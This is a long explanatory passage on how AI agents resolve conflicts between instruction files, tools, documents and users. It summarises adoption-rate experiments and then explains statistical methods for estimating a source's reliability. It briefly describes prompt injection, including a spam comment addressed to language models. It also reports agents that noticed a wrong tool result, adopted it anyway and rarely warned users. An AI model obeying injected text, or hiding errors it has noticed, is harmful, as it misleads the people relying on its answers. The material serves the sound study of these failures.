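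Mehtiyev and colleagues' results only partly fit the ranking account. When a bug report gave the faulty function's name and current location, Sonnet still searched the old folder in 12 of 20 runs. The report and the instruction file both reached the model in user messages, so a preference for instructions over tool outputs can't explain why it favoured the file. And when a tool showed that a folder was missing, the agents nearly always went elsewhere. Agents seem most likely to follow an outdated instruction when nothing prevents them from doing so, such as an instruction to use `print` in a project that uses logging.

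OpenAI's published rules don't require a model to follow an outdated line, either. An instruction no longer applies if the model suspects it is mistaken, and OpenAI wants the model to lean towards asking the user before acting on such an instruction in a way that could have serious consequences. Codex CLI's rewrites didn't meet that standard, although the runs were unattended and nobody could have answered. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow these rules.

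### Authority to instruct and reliability about facts

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes a source's reliability from its authority to give instructions. Anthropic groups tool results, documents and search results as "conversational inputs" and wants Claude to treat any instructions in them as information, not as orders. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites.

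| Source | May it direct the agent? | How good is it as evidence about the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing code | Only where the user has passed on authority, as with relevant comments | Excellent on what the program contains now |
| Recently checked instruction file | Yes, on the user's behalf | Good |
| Instruction file nobody has checked for two years | Yes, on the user's behalf | Poor on anything that changes often |
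| Unknown web page | No | Poor |

Confusing a source's authority with its accuracy causes opposite mistakes. An agent that believes a file because it has authority will keep looking for a folder that isn't there. An agent can also follow a command injected into an otherwise excellent technical article because the source is usually accurate.

An agent that refuses to follow instructions in a document can still be misled by the document's false statements. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model has to decide whether a comment on a website is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and, addressing any language model that reads it, says that it is extremely relevant and definitely not spam. Since this is a claim rather than an instruction, the model can reject it only by recognising that a spammer has every reason to make it and that the rest of the comment is plainly an advertisement.

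The same separation helps with the conflict over `print`. The code is the best evidence of what the program uses now, so the agent should believe that it uses logging. The team decides what new code *should* use, and the file is evidence of their wishes, though those may have changed. The agent may still need to ask the team about new code, even if it is certain what the program uses now.

### When the document is right and the behaviour is a fault

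Sometimes the document is current and the thing it describes is defective. If a manufacturer still guarantees that a bracket will hold 600 kg, but a sample breaks at 430 kg in a properly run test, the data sheet is wrong about that sample but still states the strength the customer paid for. Plans should assume the bracket will fail below 600 kg, and the workshop should send the batch back. Changing the data sheet to 430 kg would hide the defect.

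Programs that handle money often store it as a whole number of cents, because computers can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 plus 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004. If a project's documentation requires whole cents but its code uses floating-point numbers, the code probably needs correcting.

An agent following Xu and Wu's sentence would copy the code in this case too. They tested the sentence only in projects where they had designated the file as outdated, so their figures don't show what harm it would do elsewhere. The sentence replaces one fixed order of sources with its opposite. If agents respond to it the same way whether the file or the code is right, it improves their choices only when the file is the outdated source in more than about half of all conflicts. Neither study measured that share. The sentence applies only to conventions,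 so an agent asked to fix a function that returns the wrong answer could still use the documentation to find the right answer.

Copying a poor convention can be safer for now. If a program stores amounts in dollars, a new function that stores cents may produce bills that are wrong by a factor of a hundred. The agent should match the existing code, report the conflict and let the team convert everything at once.

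You can often tell from the project's history whether the documentation or the code is out of date. In all three of Mehtiyev and colleagues' cases, the history showed that maintainers had moved the code after writing the line of documentation, so the line was wrong. If the line is newer than the code, the team may be in the middle of a change. If twenty modules match the documentation and one doesn't, the mistake is more likely to be in that module.

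A conflict over an outdated path is easier to settle than one over an outdated convention. Mehtiyev and colleagues point out that a script can check whether a path exists without anyone deciding whether the file or the code is right, though a person may still have to judge whether the missing path is an error. They also suggest treating "no tests ran" as a failure and having agents propose a correction whenever they work around a missing path. They didn't test these measures.

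## What AI systems do when a source contradicts them

People usually give advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. The psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger, who studied this in 2000, called it egocentric discounting and attributed it to people knowing the reasons for their own opinions but not for their advisers'. If two people are equally good at estimating a bracket's strength and their errors are unrelated, taking the midpoint of their estimates halves the typical squared error. Moving only 30% of the way towards the other person's figure reduces it by 42%, so discounting the advice loses some accuracy, though not much in this case.

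In recent experiments, language models mostly erred by giving up their own correct answers because a tool, a document or a user supplied wrong ones.

### Agents whose tools return wrong results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models by altering what their tools returned. In the first task, agents answered 418 factual questions using web search, and the researchers rewrote the results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. In the second, agents asked another language model to summarise papers and novels, and each summary contained a false claim. In the third, agents solved 300 arithmetic problems with a tool that runs code. The researchers multiplied or divided every number it returned by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

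| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adopted the wrong result | Adopted it where they were right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

An agent that can't answer a question by itself has good reason to look up the answer and adopt the result. The last column is more worrying because it covers cases where the tool replaced an answer the model could give correctly by itself. Even then, an agent may reasonably accept a search result that names a newer chancellor than the one it would have named. But the rate stayed above one half even for facts that never change. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey that never reached orbit, when given the altered results.

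Agents sometimes adopted even absurd answers, though less often. When the search results gave "11" or another unrelated value as the answer, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and impossible figures 36.9% of the time.

Each model's level of trust depended on the tool. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted only 4.9% of the wrong results from the code executor but 67.7% of those from search. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without help but adopted 60.4% of the executor's wrong answers. Four larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, tried a subset of the search questions. They adopted about half of the wrong answers overall, and 33% to 40% on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

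The search task was hard to pass because the researchers removed the correct answer from every result, so an agent that searched again would find more support for the same mistake. The code executor's fault was easier to detect because the executor altered every number it returned. An agent could have exposed the fault by running a sum with a known answer.

### Whether it matters who supplies the wrong answer

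Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same wrong material in three different ways.

| Material | Adopted from a tool | Adopted from the user | Adopted from text headed as context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Arithmetic results | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The source made a large difference only in arithmetic, possibly because a model still works out the sum when a user supplies a figure, but doesn't once it has sent the sum to a code executor. The conditions also differed in whether the model could use tools, so the gap between 40.2% and 1.8% doesn't measure only how much more it trusts a tool than a person.

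Kawada and Kellis also found, in nine models, that wrong answers to arithmetic problems were more persuasive from a tool than from a user. Models adopted a user's wrong answer more often when the user wrote that a calculator had shown it than when the user wrote only that they believed it, typically by about 18 percentage points. That gap is ten times the 1.8% in the table. Kawada and Kellis concentrated on problems that each model sometimes got wrong, which may be why users misled models more easily in their experiments. The models had no evidence that the calculator existed, so anyone who can write to a model can make a claim more persuasive by attributing it to a tool.

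Documents have a smaller advantage over users. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), 27 models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a short assertion from a user, a document or both. Documents had more influence in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, but the average difference was modest. The models were bad at telling good assertions from bad ones. On average, they accepted a correct assertion 78% to 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong, depending on the questions and the source. But when their own answer was right and the assertion was wrong, they kept their answer only 31% to 41% of the time.

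### How much a model's own opinion counts

Kawada and Kellis give the example of a model computing 4 × 28 + 15 when a calculator reports 137. The correct answer is 127. Checking the last digit would catch a report of 138 but not 137. If the model tends to carry one ten too many, it may already assign 137 a fairly high probability, so the report reinforces a mistake it was likely to make anyway.

Kawada and Kellis measured the probability each model assigned to an answer before and after a report. The *prior weight* is their term for the share of the earlier opinion that remains afterward. It is 1 for an ideal reasoner, because under Bayes' rule the earlier odds should count in full.

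Suppose the correct answer is 127, and a model favours it over 137 by 16 to 1, or four doublings. The calculator's report counts for three doublings in favour of 137. With a prior weight of 1, the model still favours 127 after the report, by one doubling, or 2 to 1. With a prior weight of 0.5, the model's initial odds count for only two doublings, so the same report leads it to favour the wrong answer, 137, by 2 to 1.

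In arithmetic, all nine models discounted their own earlier opinion when a source contradicted them, whereas people discount the adviser's. The weight each model gave its earlier opinion was between 0.20 and 0.65, and it was lower when a tool contradicted the model than when a user did. Gemma-4-E4B gave its earlier opinion a weight of 0.60 when a user contradicted it and zero when a tool did.

The models still accepted some wrong answers more readily than others. Gemma-4-31B adopted its most common wrong answer 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. A tool that shares the model's mistakes is therefore more dangerous than you would expect from its error rate, and different language models often share mistakes.

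The experiments also confirmed that the same reports can help a beginner and harm an expert. On problems that models almost never solved alone, even a wrong answer close to the right one raised their success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems they solved 76% of the time alone, the same kind of report cut their success rate to 22%.

### Adopting answers they had rejected

Kawada and Kellis then tested twelve models on logic puzzles, which require marking each variable in a list true or false so that every rule in a set holds. Finding a solution is hard, but anyone can check a proposed one by going through the rules. The researchers showed the models a proposed solution that broke at least one rule and asked them to solve the puzzle. The models adopted the faulty solutions 93% to 100% of the time.

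In separate trials, the models only had to judge whether the same solutions were valid. When they had room to work through the solutions, eleven of the twelve models correctly rejected at least 90% of them. Yet Kawada and Kellis found that, when solving the puzzle, a model had still adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions it rejected in these trials. Qwen3-32B adopted every faulty solution, even though it rejected all of them when asked only to judge. Models adopted rejected solutions less consistently on problems from physics and molecular biology, where the rate ranged from 42% to 99% and was above 80% in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task where the models could check solutions well enough for a meaningful comparison.

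The models judged solutions and solved puzzles in separate trials, so a model that adopted a faulty solution hadn't seen its own rejection of it. It may also have been unable to find a better one, since the weakest model could solve only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided. Most models also did little checking. On the science problems, ten of the twelve typically wrote no more than 33 tokens (short pieces of text) of working, out of an allowance of 4,096. The exception was Gemma-4-31B, which adopted 45% of wrong answers when it wrote least and 21% when it wrote most. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from models skipping checks they are able to make.

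Yang and colleagues have better evidence of models noticing a problem and going ahead anyway, because they examined the reasoning that led to the answer. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong result from the code executor, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of runs and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. Those percentages exclude runs in which noticing the conflict prevented the mistake, so they don't measure how often noticing helps. They do show that ignorance doesn't explain most of these errors.

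Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a wrong result included a warning, so users would rarely have learned of the error. Muse Glimmer-30B wrote most of those warnings. Excluding its answers, the rate was 1.5%.

### Recognising the better source and following it

A model may fail to discount a poor source because it doesn't identify the source as poor, or because it does but doesn't use that information when choosing what to accept. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios to distinguish these two causes. In the central test, two sources gave opposite reports. Trusted checks had confirmed seven of the first source's eight earlier reports and four of the second's. The models had to identify the source with the better record and, in a separate request, choose which report to accept. The researchers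 then swapped the two records, changed nothing else and asked again.

Someone who weighs reports by error rates would change sides every time. The better record gives a likelihood ratio of about 7, and the other gives 1. The table shows the results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
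| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

All six models identified the better source, but only GPT-6 Sol always answered accordingly. Its perfect score doesn't prove that it gave the records the right weight. The models had to pick one of two answers, so a model that gave the better source only slightly more weight would also have scored 100.

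Models that ignored the records still chose systematically. Qwen3.5-27B changed its choices by less than one point when the records were reversed, but by 44 points when the same reports appeared in a different order. GPT-5.4 was much more sensitive to whether two reports came from separate observations, which moved its choices by 70 points in one test. When a trusted record settled the question, most models were right at least 96% of the time, so their difficulty was in weighing uncertain reports rather than reading them.

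### Labels, dates and repetition

Models also prefer some kinds of source to others, even without information about any source's record. For *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented people, buildings and events, along with the newspapers, government agencies and individuals that reported on them. They gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts and measured how much naming the sources changed the models' answers. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. An academic title only slightly increased the models' preference for a person.

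Asking a model which sources it finds credible is an imperfect way to predict this behaviour. When Schuster and colleagues asked, the models stated the same preference more strongly than their behaviour showed it in 139 of 195 comparisons, but stated the opposite preference in 38.

Repeating a claim from a less credible source could also reverse the models' preferences. The other studies found less effect from repetition. Qwen3.5-27B moved by only two points when Zhang and colleagues repeated a report, compared with 59 when a second speaker reported a separate observation instead of relaying the first. The nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested largely ignored an identical second message from a tool. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues' scenarios stated which observation each report came from, and a tool that returns the same output twice is clearly repeating itself. Models may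 give repetition less weight when they can tell where it came from.

Dates seem to influence small models more than warnings about quality do. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven small models could predict if a risk score would be high or low from a series of readings and a written summary that contradicted each other. The models followed the more recent source fairly consistently, but often failed to prefer the reliable source when the other showed signs of being unreliable. For the readings, the sign was that half were missing, which is a weak warning because missing values aren't false and the remaining eight readings could still show a clear trend.

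Some larger models don't give dates more weight than reliability. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the source's record moved Grok 4.3's choices by 73 points and the time of an event moved them by 58, compared with 6 and 68 for GPT-5.4.

Carletti and colleagues found the worst failures when an outside forecasting tool contradicted the observations. When the observations came before the forecast, some Qwen and Gemma models were wrong nearly every time, although they predicted almost perfectly from the observations alone. The prompt had explained that the tool used those same observations, so its forecast contained no new data.

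### Prompts, labels and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how to handle conflicts. Yang and colleagues tried three such instructions on six models: to compare a tool's result with what the model already knew, to verify a conflicting result with further tool calls, and to report the conflict to the user.

| Instruction | Wrong search results adopted | Wrong summaries adopted | Wrong arithmetic adopted | Accuracy when search was right |
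|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Report | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

The instruction to compare reduced mistakes most for search and summaries, but it also made the models doubt good results. In search, it prevented 7.8 mistakes per hundred wrong results and lost 3.3 correct answers per hundred correct results. Even if every prevented mistake became a correct answer, the instruction would increase correct answers overall only when search was wrong on more than about 30% of questions. Verifying prevented fewer mistakes in search, but without the same loss of correct answers. It might work better with real search engines, where a second search can find the right answer.

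Reliability labels helped less. When the researchers labelled wrong search results "Low" and told the models to consider the labels, the models adopted 70.3% of them, compared with 74.9% of those labelled "High". Numerical scores worked no better, as models adopted 71.5% of wrong results with a reliability score of 0.10 and 73.7% of those with a score of 0.95. That difference is about two points, but under the error-rate view, it should be very large.

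Zhang and colleagues got a much bigger response by adding a rule for using the information. Restating the facts about each source next to the question raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B. Organising those facts into a table-like list added nothing, but adding a general principle for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. Over the same steps, the effect rose from 5 points to 65 in a second model of the same size and hardly changed in a smaller one. The models could probably make more use of the rule than of Yang and colleagues' labels, because in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios two sources disagreed and the record distinguished them. In the search task, every source supported the same wrong answer and only the model's memory opposed it.

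The difference fits the idea that a model can have information without using it. A label supplies information, so it doesn't help in that case. A rule for weighing the evidence can help the model use what it has, if the model is able to follow the rule.

Training has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues tried four common methods on three models. The most consistent method rewarded models for preferring answers that resisted a wrong search result. It reduced adoption of wrong results in all three, but by no more than 4.7 points, and it made the model that improved most less accurate when search results were correct. Li and colleagues report that training on varied combinations of user and document assertions made models significantly better at distinguishing good assertions from bad. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the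 models' original source preferences. Their goal was easier, because a model can detect repetition from the text alone but needs outside knowledge to resist a plausible false search result.

Rejecting a bad source is also of limited use if the model has nothing to replace it with. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with accurate search results, misleading ones and none. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with accurate results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with misleading ones. An older Qwen model scored 44.8, 22.3 and 4.7. Recognising and ignoring every misleading result would bring GPT-4o back to about 53, but the Qwen model only to about 22. The Qwen model gained more from finding better evidence, scoring 39.1 when its early results were misleading but later searches returned accurate ones.

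Those very low scores may not all reflect false beliefs. In a related task where agents judged whether a claim was true, one model given misleading evidence was right only 3.1% of the time, far below chance. It may often have found the evidence insufficient or failed to give a usable answer.

### What invented conflicts leave out

Researchers constructed the conflicts in all these experiments so that they could change one thing at a time and know which answer was right. But this also means that the adoption rates measure how often agents adopt a source's answer when it is wrong, not how often they are misled in ordinary use.

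Relying heavily on a tool can be sensible if the tool is usually right. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the six models answered about 53% of the search questions correctly without search and 94% with accurate search results. An agent that accepted every search result would therefore do better than one that never searched, unless search was wrong on more than about 44% of questions. In arithmetic, the models were right about 86% of the time on their own and almost always with a working code executor, so always accepting the executor's output would be better unless it was wrong more than about 14% of the time.

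Real errors also look different from invented ones. A mistaken web page usually carries an old date or appears beside others that disagree with it, and an agent can use those clues. But an attacker may choose falsehoods that the target model is likely to believe, which could make real conflicts harder to resolve than invented ones. The outdated instruction files that misled coding agents were genuine errors, but they too came from only a few projects.

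Deployed agents also work under their developers' instructions, and many can ask a person before acting. None of these experiments tested all of these conditions together. To find out whether an agent trusts its search tool too much, a developer has to measure how often the tool is wrong on the questions the agent's users ask.

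## How to estimate the reliability of a source

To find out how often a search tool is wrong, someone has to record its reports and later learn whether each was true. The same method works for an engineer, a data sheet or another agent.

| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source and version | Search tool, version 2.3 | An update can change how often the tool is wrong |
| Class of question | Strength of steel brackets | A good record on steel may not carry over to glue |
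| Report | The bracket will fail at 500 kg | A vague report can't turn out wrong |
| Stated confidence | 90% | Claims made at 90% should come true nine times in ten |
| Outcome, and how someone established it | Broke at 430 kg in a load test | A mistaken outcome counts against a source that was right |

A source's track record needs to include its failures as well as its successes. In Douven and Kriegeskorte's simulation, agents did not count the times an informant did worse than they did, so an informant that an agent consulted often could collect more credit than a better one it had rarely asked.

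Sometimes we never learn whether a source's judgment was right. If nobody uses the brackets an engineer rejects, her record will cover only her approvals. The workshop can fill the gap by breaking a few rejected brackets chosen at random. Testing only the doubtful ones would make her look less reliable than she is, just as the models in *HALLMARK* did badly on papers that an earlier check had already got wrong.

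### From a record to an estimate

Suppose an engineer has judged 17 of 20 brackets correctly. Her true rate may be 0.85, but someone with a rate of 0.75 could easily have got the same result. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally probable beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a rate *r* afterwards is proportional to *r*¹⁷(1 − *r*)³. This is a Beta(18, 4) distribution, whose parameters are her numbers of right and wrong judgements plus one each. Its mean is 18/22, or 0.82, and her true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.64 and 0.95. After 170 correct judgements out of 200, the range would narrow to between 0.79 and 0.89. The calculation gives old and recent judgements equal weight, so it assumes that her reliability hasn't changed.

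A single score can hide how a source errs. Suppose two engineers have each judged ten bad brackets and ten good ones, and each was right 17 times. The likelihood ratios below come from adding one to each count, as before.

| | Bad brackets rejected | Good brackets approved | Likelihood ratio of a rejection, for failure | Likelihood ratio of an approval, for holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious engineer | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2.75 | 8 |
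| Lenient engineer | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 | 2.75 |

Both have the same overall score, but a planning system should pay more attention to the cautious engineer's approvals and the lenient engineer's rejections.

Without the one added to each count, the lenient engineer's false-alarm rate would be zero, and a single rejection from her would prove a bracket bad. Ten cases are too few to justify that certainty. Her true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.28, which would lower the ratio for her rejections from 8 to 2.3.

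### Learning from similar sources

A new engineer who gets one of her first three brackets right would have an estimated rate of 0.40, which is hard to believe if engineers average 75%. The system can start instead from the distribution of rates among engineers. If those rates typically differ from the average by about nine percentage points, a Beta(15, 5) distribution describes the spread. It works like a prior record of 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones, to which the system adds each engineer's own results.

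| Engineer's record | Estimate starting from no knowledge | Estimate starting from other engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 right out of 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 right out of 3 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 17 right out of 20 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 170 right out of 200 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The average of similar sources largely determines the reliability estimate for a source with a short record, and hardly affects the estimate for one with a long record. The weight given to the average should also depend on how much the sources really differ. If the engineers' scores vary no more than they would by chance, the system should treat all the engineers as average. If the scores vary much more than that, the average is a poor guide to any one engineer.

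### Which questions belong together

All these counts depend on which class of questions you choose. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, uses this as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their example, a woman looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and recognises a maple tree. The process that produced her belief belongs to several classes: forming beliefs by sight, classifying trees by the shape of their leaves, and classifying trees behind a solid obstruction (the window). People are right at different rates in each class, and reliabilism doesn't specify which rate decides whether her belief is justified.

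Someone keeping a record of a source's answers can avoid the philosophical question of which class of cases is the right one, because any class will do if it predicts the source's next answer well. Finding such a class is still hard. Suppose an engineer has been right about 90 of 100 steel brackets and 6 of 10 glued joints. Her combined rate is 0.87, which is far too high for glued joints. But a narrower class, such as glued joints on oak in damp rooms, may contain no past cases.

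The system can compromise by using a broad class to inform its estimate for a narrow one, much as it used other engineers to judge a newcomer. If her record on steel counts as ten cases of evidence about glue, her estimated rate on glue is 0.75. As results from more glued joints come in, the estimate depends more on them and less on her record with steel. The system can test a proposed split by checking whether it improves predictions of later results. It should also choose the classes before seeing which ones favour a source, because someone who wants to trust an engineer can nearly always find a class in which she has never been wrong.

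### Cooke's seed questions

People usually consult experts about things nobody can check yet, such as how much an ice sheet will melt by 2100, so Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which he developed in the 1980s, scores experts on seed questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. Analysts have used the method for food-borne disease, nuclear safety and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

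For each question, an expert gives three figures. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. If she judges her uncertainty well, then over many questions the true values will fall into the four intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula that compares this pattern with the actual results:

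*T* = 2*N* × sum of *s* log(*s*/*p*)

Here *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in an interval and *p* is the share that should have. The expert's first score, her statistical accuracy, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance.

Her second score is higher when her ranges are narrower. For each question, the analyst adds up *p* log(*p*/*r*) over the four intervals, where *r* is the fraction of the range of plausible answers that an interval covers, and then averages the sums over the questions. An expert's weight is the product of her two scores. Suppose two experts answer ten questions about strength, with plausible answers from 0 to 1,000 kg, and always give ranges as wide as those below.

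| | Careful expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|
| Her three figures | 300, 500, 700 kg | 450, 500, 550 kg |
| True values in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of the weight | 99% | 1% |

The overconfident expert's narrow ranges triple her information score, but six of the ten true values fell outside them. Statistical accuracy dominates the product of the two scores because it varies much more than information does. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies in which the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

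The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights. She usually also sets a minimum accuracy below which an expert gets no weight, choosing the minimum that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

### Do the weights predict anything?

Weighted forecasts beat a plain average in all but one of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, but they had an unfair advantage because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. The statistician Robert Clemen was the first to check how the weights did on other questions. He left out one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and predicted the missing one. Weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance.

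Colson and Cooke used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, repeating this for every possible split. Weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and weighting did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of weighting doing better in at least 42 would be about one in five million. Cooke invented the method, so he had an interest in the result, but he has made the data public.

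Weighting the experts helped by narrowing the ranges. Statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was slightly worse with weights, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for the plain average (a perfect forecaster would average 0.5). For a single best figure, much of the gain comes from asking for ranges at all. When Cooke and colleagues averaged only the experts' middle figures, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with their best weighted method and 1.46 times as large as with an equal-weight average of the experts' full distributions. The weights themselves therefore reduced the error by only about a tenth.

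For one seed question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of American ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their median estimates was 533 because a few very high guesses pulled it up. The median of their combined distribution was close to 200, even when all the experts were weighted equally.

Weighting experts makes sense only if they differ by more than luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, giving each imaginary expert a random mix of real experts' answers. If the differences were only luck, about 2 of the 49 real panels should have had an average accuracy in the top 5% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. They still estimate that in about a fifth of panels the experts may not differ, and in those panels equal weights would do just as well.

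### How many seed questions are enough

Most studies use between 7 and 17 seed questions, which is too few to rank individual experts with confidence. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In a study of ice sheets that used 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights, leaving out three questions each time. Eight experts received weight in at least one version, and seven of those eight had all the weight in some versions and none in others. The 42 wins are therefore good evidence for the method in general, but not for the weight it gives a particular expert.

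Seed questions can also overlap. If every question concerns brackets from one batch and the factory has quietly switched to a weaker steel, even a perfectly calibrated engineer will overestimate nearly all the answers. The formula then counts her failure to foresee one event as ten separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. As with sources that share errors, the effective number of questions that share a cause is smaller than their count. For three real social science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones, though the estimate depends on how one models the overlap. Spreading ten questions over different causes is therefore better than adding ten more of the same kind.

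### When nobody knows the answers

Sometimes there are no seed questions, only several sources reporting on the same cases. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for patients' records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may not be available. The algorithm estimates the answers, uses them to estimate each source's error rates, uses those rates to improve the answers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

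Suppose three inspectors judge five brackets, and the algorithm begins by accepting the majority verdict on each.

| Bracket | Inspector A | Inspector B | Inspector C | Majority | Probability of failure after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | 0.69 |
| 2 | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | 0.69 |
| 3 | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | 0 |
| 4 | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | 0 |
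| 5 | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | 0.53 |

By the majority's verdicts, two brackets fail and three hold. Inspector A reported failure for both of the failing brackets and for one of the three that hold. B and C each reported failure for one of the two failing brackets and one of the three that hold. The algorithm then applies these rates to each bracket. For bracket 5, where A reported "fails" and the others "holds", it multiplies:

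if it fails: 2/5 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.100

if it holds: 3/5 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.089

The probability that bracket 5 fails is 0.100 divided by 0.189, or 0.53, so one round has overturned the majority verdict. A's verdict now outweighs those of B and C because A agreed with the majority on the other four brackets, while B and C kept contradicting each other. In the next round, bracket 5 counts as 0.53 of a failing bracket and 0.47 of a sound one, and its probability of failure rises to 0.68.

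Five brackets are too few for a real analysis. The zeros for brackets 3 and 4 arise only because there were two failing brackets and A caught both. Adding one to each count would again remove this false certainty.

### How shared errors defeat the algorithm

The multiplication assumes that the inspectors err independently. Suppose B and C read the same faulty gauge and always give the same answer. They then form the majority on every bracket, so the algorithm gives them perfect scores and counts every disagreement as A's error. It ranks A last even if A used a good gauge and was the most accurate of the three. Further rounds can't correct this, because the perfect scores make the algorithm treat B's and C's answers as certain.

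Language models tend to get the same questions wrong. On 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs in one of Kohli's tests, none of the nine models gave the right answer, though independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Weighting the votes can't recover the right answer in these cases, because no model gave it. Dawid and Skene's algorithm closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

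Shared errors also make a record look longer than it is. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten model judges compare pairs of answers. They then repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one set of questions. They found a significant difference between two sets of answers in 79% of the draws when they counted all 1,000 votes separately, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

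### Weaver

Developers use language models as verifiers to score whether another model's answer is right. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, a system that estimates how reliable each verifier is from how often it agrees with the others.

The simplest case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three verifiers X, Y and Z err independently and each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If X is right at rate *a* and Y at rate *b*, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so:

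agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

which rearranges to (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1) = 2 × agreement − 1.

Suppose X and Y agree 74% of the time, X and Z 66%, and Y and Z 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve X and dividing by the third gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.64, where *a* is X's accuracy, so X is right 90% of the time. The same steps, which don't require knowing any of the correct answers, give 80% for Y and 70% for Z.

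The method gives wrong estimates when two verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose their accuracies stay the same, but Y and Z now agree 80% of the time because they tend to misjudge the same answers.

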